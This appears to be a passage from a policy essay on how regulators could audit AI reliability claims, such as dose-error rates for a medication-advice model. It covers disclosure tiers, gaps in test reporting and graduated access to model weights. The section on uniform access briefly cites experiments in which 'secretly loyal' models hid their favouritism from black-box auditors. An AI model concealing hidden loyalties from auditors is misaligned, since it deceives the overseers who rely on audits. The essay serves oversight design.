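- For claim (c), that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, it should ask to search for overdoses on site with the weights. If the search finds nothing, the developer should still switch to a claim about what its dose filter blocks.

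Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the model gets 0.05% of routine questions wrong and 2% of questions about children's doses wrong, claim (a) becomes false once questions about children's doses exceed about 2.6% of the total. The regulator could set the finding to lapse when they reach 2% of the total, before the claim fails.

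Few regulators have the staff to retest every product. Grading 10,500 answers takes 350 hours, so 200 files a year would need about 40 full-time pharmacists. *Trust but Verify* concludes that even California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Brundage and colleagues suggest automating audit procedures where possible and hiring subcontractors to supply missing expertise. If the files followed a standard format, a program could recalculate all 200 results, and four pharmacists could retest a random 20. Each false claim would then have a 10% chance of being retested, so to deter false claims, the fine would have to be more than ten times the company's gain from the claim.

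### What developers report now

Public reporting falls far short of such a file. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. The maximum answer length, which changed the verdict on the medication model's file, was missing for 95.6%. None of the records linked to a test plan registered in advance.

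For 180 combinations of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Comparisons like this are rare because 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

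Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged over 31 reporting formats, 30% of records gave the number of samples behind a margin of error. The two papers share data, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also measure what reached public databases, and a developer may well have the missing settings in its own logs. If so, a disclosure rule would mostly make companies release information they already have.

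An undisclosed setting can greatly affect a model's score. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the same Llama model on the same test of general knowledge. The difference came from the software that ran the test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, closely read three of the more detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google's report left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. None of the three specified what results would have led to a different conclusion.

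The format of a test can also hide a change. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on virology questions with one right choice. When the test's creators required the models to find every right choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An easy format could also hide a decline in the medication model. These reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

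### What the public, the auditor and the regulator see

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of information about a developer's own tests. The minimal level contains only assertions. The substantial level gives the method, sample size, confidence intervals and the share of the relevant distribution that the test covers. The comprehensive level includes full reports and transcripts.

Reliability results are safer to publish than details of dangerous capabilities, so developers can give the public the substantial level of disclosure and the auditor the comprehensive level.

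| Part of the file | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, test plan and decision rule | All | All | All |
| Results | Sample size, wrong answers, margin of error, number of runs | Every item-level record | Every item-level record |
| Test questions | A few examples, and the rest after retirement | All | All |
| Grading | Method and error rates | Code and original marks | Code and original marks |
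| Version and settings | Version, date and hashes | Full instructions, filters and settings | Full instructions, filters and settings |
| Usage data | Share of questions by broad topic | Random sample without identifying details | Random sample without identifying details |
| Changes | Dated list | Full record | Full record, with advance notice |
| Weights | No | On site, if the claim calls for it | On site, if the claim calls for it |

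The auditor and the regulator see nearly the same things, but the auditor sees them only for one product during one audit. The regulator can look at any file at any time and also receives the reports of every auditor the developer hires.

Reuel and colleagues present the same record in two ways. Researchers get a list of missing settings, while other readers are told in plain language that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The plain version, designed partly for regulators, would suit an official choosing which products to check, but not one recalculating a failure rate.

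Publishing test questions would let developers train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests withholding some questions, limiting access to verified users, or publishing after a delay. A delay works well for the medication model because the regulator picks new questions for each test, so the old ones can't affect a later verdict. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing a whole test.

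Patients' privacy is harder to protect. A question about a rare disease can identify someone even without a name, and a regulator may want to keep records that a patient wants deleted. One compromise is for the regulator to pick a random sample of each month's conversations. The developer removes identifying details from the sample and deletes the rest on its usual schedule. The public table should merge any topic that only a handful of people asked about with others. Some patients will still object to strangers reading their questions, so the product should tell them about the sampling and let them opt out. If many opt out, the sample will be less representative.

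Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer with good reason to withhold a detail from the public show it to an independent third party, who then attests publicly that the developer followed good practice. That attestation would be stronger than the one METR received from OpenAI, in which the company vouched for its own results.

### Uniform or graduated access

A simpler rule would give auditors white-box access to every model that carries a reliability claim. The best argument for it is that nobody knows in advance which models have hidden problems. In the experiments with secretly loyal models, black-box techniques detected nothing when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured. A regulator that requests the weights only after seeing suspicious results would never request them for such a model.

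A uniform rule also prevents delay and bargaining. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can dispute whether a notified body has tried enough other checks to justify examining the model's parameters. Requiring every developer to keep an on-site room ready removes that dispute. It also means that a request for the parameters wouldn't warn the developer that the regulator had noticed a problem.

The first argument for graduated access is that the money spent on an on-site review could buy better evidence for some claims. Suppose a review costs $200,000. The same sum would pay pharmacists to grade 60,000 answers, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 20,000 if all of them are correct. That would be far better evidence for claim (a) than the review. A uniform rule would also expose weights to more people, often for audits that don't require them.

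Many companies can't give regulators model weights because they build on another company's model. A small firm that builds a medication model this way can hand over its instructions, filters and logs, but only the other company can provide access to the weights. A uniform rule requiring that access would make the other company host an audit for every product its customers sell, even when the audit tests claims about drug doses that it never made.

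Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both favour graduated access. Brundage and colleagues would match access to the audit's scope and the confidence it needs to provide. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Capability is a poor guide for reliability claims, though, because a minor update can double the number of wrong doses. The strength of the claim and the harm from a mistake make a better scale:

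| Situation | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Any published reliability figure | A public summary, and a full file that the regulator can inspect |
| A figure for a use where mistakes can injure people | Also a sample of real questions, and cooperation with the regulator's own test |
| A claim that depends on hidden scores | Also log-probabilities, or the scores and their formula |
| A "never" claim where a mistake could be fatal | Also on-site white-box access |

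Graduated access is the better rule if it deals with delay and hidden problems. To prevent delay, a developer should agree to on-site access before it sells a product for a high-stakes use, and the regulator should be able to use that access at short notice without having to show grounds for suspicion. To find hidden problems, the regulator can pick a few high-stakes models at random each year for a white-box search. The search may still miss the problems, but no developer could count on avoiding a search by keeping its claims modest.

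Every company that publishes a reliability figure should have to keep complete test records from the start, including logs of abandoned tests, even if nobody ever reads them. A developer can't recreate those logs once a regulator becomes suspicious.
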